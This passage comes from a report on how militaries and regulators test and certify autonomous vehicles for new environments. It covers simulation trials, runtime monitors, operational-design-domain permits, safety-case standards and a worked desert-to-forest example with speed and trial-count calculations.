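The point at which simulated data enters a test run determines which parts of the system the run tests. If the computer sends the position of a simulated tank 200 metres ahead directly to the vehicle's planner, the run tests how the planner responds, but not whether the cameras would recognise a tank among trees. To test recognition in forests, an army still needs real target vehicles, or good replicas, among real trees.

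Britain tried the combined approach at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus*, ten small and medium-sized companies spent three days showing how a simulated copy of the range could produce evidence to be checked in live trials. They linked existing models of systems to the ministry's simulation software and considered satellite navigation, weather and terrain.

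The ministry reports that the companies connected these models quickly and that the work led to longer radar and radio sensing ranges. It gives no figures on how closely the simulation matched the live runs, so the trial is evidence that such a test bed can be built, but not that its predictions can be trusted. A useful next trial would use a second test range with different terrain. The companies would record the simulator's predictions before the live runs, and the ministry would publish both the predictions and the results.

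### One task at a time

Task-based certification, another method in the guidebook, means approving a system for one task at a time. An army might approve a robot truck to follow a soldier's vehicle before approving it to navigate on its own. Because following is easier, the army could start using the truck sooner.

But a task can change with the environment. The truck can keep the vehicle in front in view for minutes at a time in open desert, but on a forest track the leader disappears around every bend, and following it includes working out where it went. A certificate is therefore safe to rely on in a new place only if it specifies the conditions as well as the task. For systems whose missions change, the guidebook lists assurance cases, mixed live and simulated testing, adversarial testing and monitoring during operation, but not task-based certification.

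### Monitoring during operation

Some checks have to happen during the mission. The guidebook's term for this is runtime assurance, in which an onboard monitor tracks the autonomy software and blocks any action it classifies as unsafe. The monitor can be much simpler than the software it checks. It might apply fixed rules, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum distance from people, and stop the vehicle when the main software is about to break one.

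Because the rules don't depend on what a model has learned, they have a better chance of working in a new place. But they still depend on the sensors and thresholds they use. A rule against entering detected water might have stopped the Waymo car in San Antonio, but a similar rule about ditches won't help if grass hides the ditch from the sensors. A tilt limit that is safe on dry rock may be too high for wet clay, so testers have to check the monitor in the new environment. They should also count false alarms, since soldiers will probably switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the truck for harmless plants.

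Testing also continues after the customer has accepted the system. This matters most for software that keeps changing as it learns in use. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. That may do little harm in a green wood, but the vehicle could fail to move on bare brown soil. A system can also lose its ability to handle rare situations while it adapts to common ones. Testers could check for both problems by running every new version on the same recorded drives from every environment.

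In practice, many projects may not get this far. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon is building more than 300, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But developers need to plan monitoring early, because the plan determines what the machine records.

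The auditors also found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The directive requires the AI in a weapon to be consistent with that plan.

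### Permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company deploying driverless cars to describe the cars' operational design domain (ODD) and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. The company needs the department's approval to add a new area or type of road. Under California's 2018 deployment rules, the company also certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The company therefore largely decides how much local testing is enough.

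The department can also withdraw permission to drive in particular conditions, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets. Stopping the whole service would also have ended city driving, where Waymo's safety record is better supported than on freeways.

Tying approval to an operational design domain (ODD) gives less protection against changes within that domain, such as the software update behind Waymo's school-bus violations or the flood in San Antonio. A regulator that waits for a company to request a larger ODD will miss such changes, so it also needs reports on software releases and incidents.

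Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. An authorisation will specify the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally there. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and it can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots from spring 2026, so the scheme has not yet been applied to a large expansion of an ODD.

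The United Nations regulation already in force for automated driving, Regulation 157, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a much broader regulation. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring in service. A new UN regulation normally takes at least six months to come into force after adoption, so adoption in June would not have made this one binding before 2027.

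Countries that apply a UN regulation accept one another's approvals, which raises the question of whether a system approved in one country will work in another. Mutual acceptance makes sense for a headlamp, which works the same way in Japan as in Germany, but an automated car encounters different signs, road markings and driving habits. Regulation 157 partly addresses this by requiring the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, though a system programmed with those rules can still misinterpret roadworks there.

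### Describing the conditions and arguing the case

A permit that names an operational design domain (ODD) is only as clear as its description of that domain. ISO 34503, an international standard published in 2023, gives developers and regulators a common way to write one. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as the type of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). An inspector can check whether a car was inside its ODD on a given afternoon if the description says "up to 2.5 mm an hour" of rain, but not if it says only "light rain".

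The standard is for road vehicles, so an army would have to add conditions such as soil, undergrowth and jamming. The standard also can't ensure that the list of conditions is complete, because a developer who never thinks of floodwater won't say whether the car can handle it.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case from the developer, which sets out claims about the system's safety, the reasoning behind them and the evidence. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessor to check it, but it doesn't prescribe tests or a pass mark. The developer must also choose measurements that would show, once the system is in use, that a claim was wrong.

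This flexibility suits a change of environment, because the developer can check which steps of the argument relied on the old environment. But a skilled writer can make a poor case look thorough, so an assessor needs to look for missing claims as well as check the ones made.

### A ground vehicle moves from desert to forest

Suppose an army wants to use an unarmed two-ton supply vehicle on forest tracks, and the vehicle has passed desert tests at up to 15 m/s. The forest has wet soil, ditches hidden by plants, and tree cover that weakens satellite and radio signals. Soldiers walk along the same tracks.

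The army wants to claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for those soldiers and that it needs rescuing on fewer than 10% of trips. These claims depend on smaller ones, each with its own evidence. The second column assumes that the developers haven't changed the relevant hardware or software since the desert tests.

| Claim | Evidence that carries over | Evidence to repeat in the forest | Limit until then |
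|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops on command | tests of the stop button and electronics | stopping distance on mud and wet leaves | 4 m/s |
| It detects hazards in time | sensor calibration | detection of ditches, branches and people behind plants | daylight; no people on the track ahead |
| It follows its planned path | tests of the steering hardware | path errors on mud and slopes, at each permitted speed | no steep slopes |
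| It knows where it is | checks that it notices a lost satellite signal | position errors under trees | surveyed tracks only |
| It stops if it loses radio contact | tests of the timer that triggers the stop | radio range in the forest | an operator follows in another vehicle |
| Its monitor blocks unsafe actions | tests that the monitor can override the main software | thresholds and false alarms | the operator can stop the vehicle at any time |

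Little of the desert evidence about perception carries over. In ALTER's tests, for example, models trained on dry hills labelled the forest more accurately after some local training. Results for the electronics carry over much better, because a stop button doesn't depend on the terrain. Water and cold could still damage the button, so the army should check that the desert programme included tests for both.

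The speed limit comes from a short calculation. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after time t and then brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a).

In the desert, the vehicle detects obstacles 30 metres away, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it can stop in time from 15 m/s. If it brakes at only 3 m/s² in the forest and detects some ditches just 5 metres away, the highest safe speed falls to about 4.2 m/s, so the army sets the limit at 4 m/s. The limit has to be based on the hazard detected at the shortest distance, even if the vehicle can detect others, such as tree trunks, at 20 metres.

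The 5 metres is an assumption and should be labelled as one in the case. If testers later find a ditch that the vehicle detects only at 3 metres, the limit drops to 3 m/s. If better software detects every ditch in the tests at 12 metres, the limit could rise to about 7 m/s, provided that path errors are still acceptable at that speed, which testers couldn't establish from a slow trial.

For the rescue claim, the army can use the zero-failure formula from the start of this report. If the vehicle completes one trip at each of 29 different forest sites without needing rescue, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.8%, just under the target. Allowing one failure requires 46 sites. The army should choose between 29 and 46 before the first trip, because testers who plan 29 trips and add more after a failure will pass a bad vehicle more often than the formula implies. The sites should also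 be a fair sample of the forest, including tracks that look difficult.

Five hundred desert trips without a failure wouldn't reduce the number of forest trips needed by much. They are evidence that a broken axle or a computer crash is less likely, but they provide little evidence about whether the vehicle will detect ditches. If the records separate mechanical failures from perception failures, an assessor could give the desert results full weight for the former and none for the latter.

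The 29 trips provide almost no support for the claim about soldiers' safety. Even if nobody gets hurt, the record would be compatible with an injury rate of nearly 10% per trip. The claim has to rest on the operating limits, which are a low speed, a clear track and an operator who can stop the vehicle. Lifting those limits requires different evidence, such as many staged encounters with dummies behind bushes. The army should lift them one at a time so that it can tell which change caused any new problem.

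### The cost of waiting

Officials who want to speed up the process argue that delay harms soldiers. For example, until a supply robot is approved, a person has to drive the truck. The White House memorandum blames "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the military's adoption of AI. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The guidebook also lists as a risk the cost and delay that burdensome or outdated testing adds.

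Hegseth applied this argument to counter-drone systems in a memo of 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

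The memo also bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This makes sense for much of the safety evidence. If the Army has shown that an interceptor's warhead is safe to store, the Navy gains little by showing it again.

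It is hard to decide whether a new environment is a material change. A radar that finds small drones over desert may lose them among seagulls at a port, even though the system, its settings and its purpose are the same. An official who calls the port a material change has to defend the delay, so it will often be easier to accept the old results. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by requiring every shared test report to state the terrain, weather and radio interference during the tests, so that an official could see that nobody had tested the radar near birds.

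Owen Daniels of Georgetown University counters in Military Times that responsible AI is the same thing as AI that works in operations. The reported launch failures of the HX-2 support his argument, since fielding drones that fail to launch saves an army little time.

The tests also needn't take long. At three sites a day, one supply vehicle would finish its 29 forest trips in ten days. It could already carry supplies at 4 m/s with an operator behind it. Most of the delay in real programmes probably comes from waiting for ranges, permits and signatures, and those waits could be cut without losing any evidence.

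Slow testing is also a problem in war because a drone's test results may be out of date by the time it reaches the front. For cheap drones whose failure harms nobody, sending a few dozen to the front with observers may well be the best test available. This doesn't apply to a weapon that picks its own targets, since a wrong choice could kill civilians or friendly troops.

The leaders of the project to create the new command also want proof from the field. The Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, and commanders in Europe and the Pacific may choose different ones. Letting each region choose makes sense if the systems perform differently there. But a commander in the Pacific who relies on combat results from Europe has the same problem as the buyer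 of a drone proven in Ukraine, and waiting for combat in the Pacific would mean risking his own soldiers to test the system. An exercise on a Pacific island, with the opposing side free to jam and hide, would give him some evidence of how the system performs there before he needs it.
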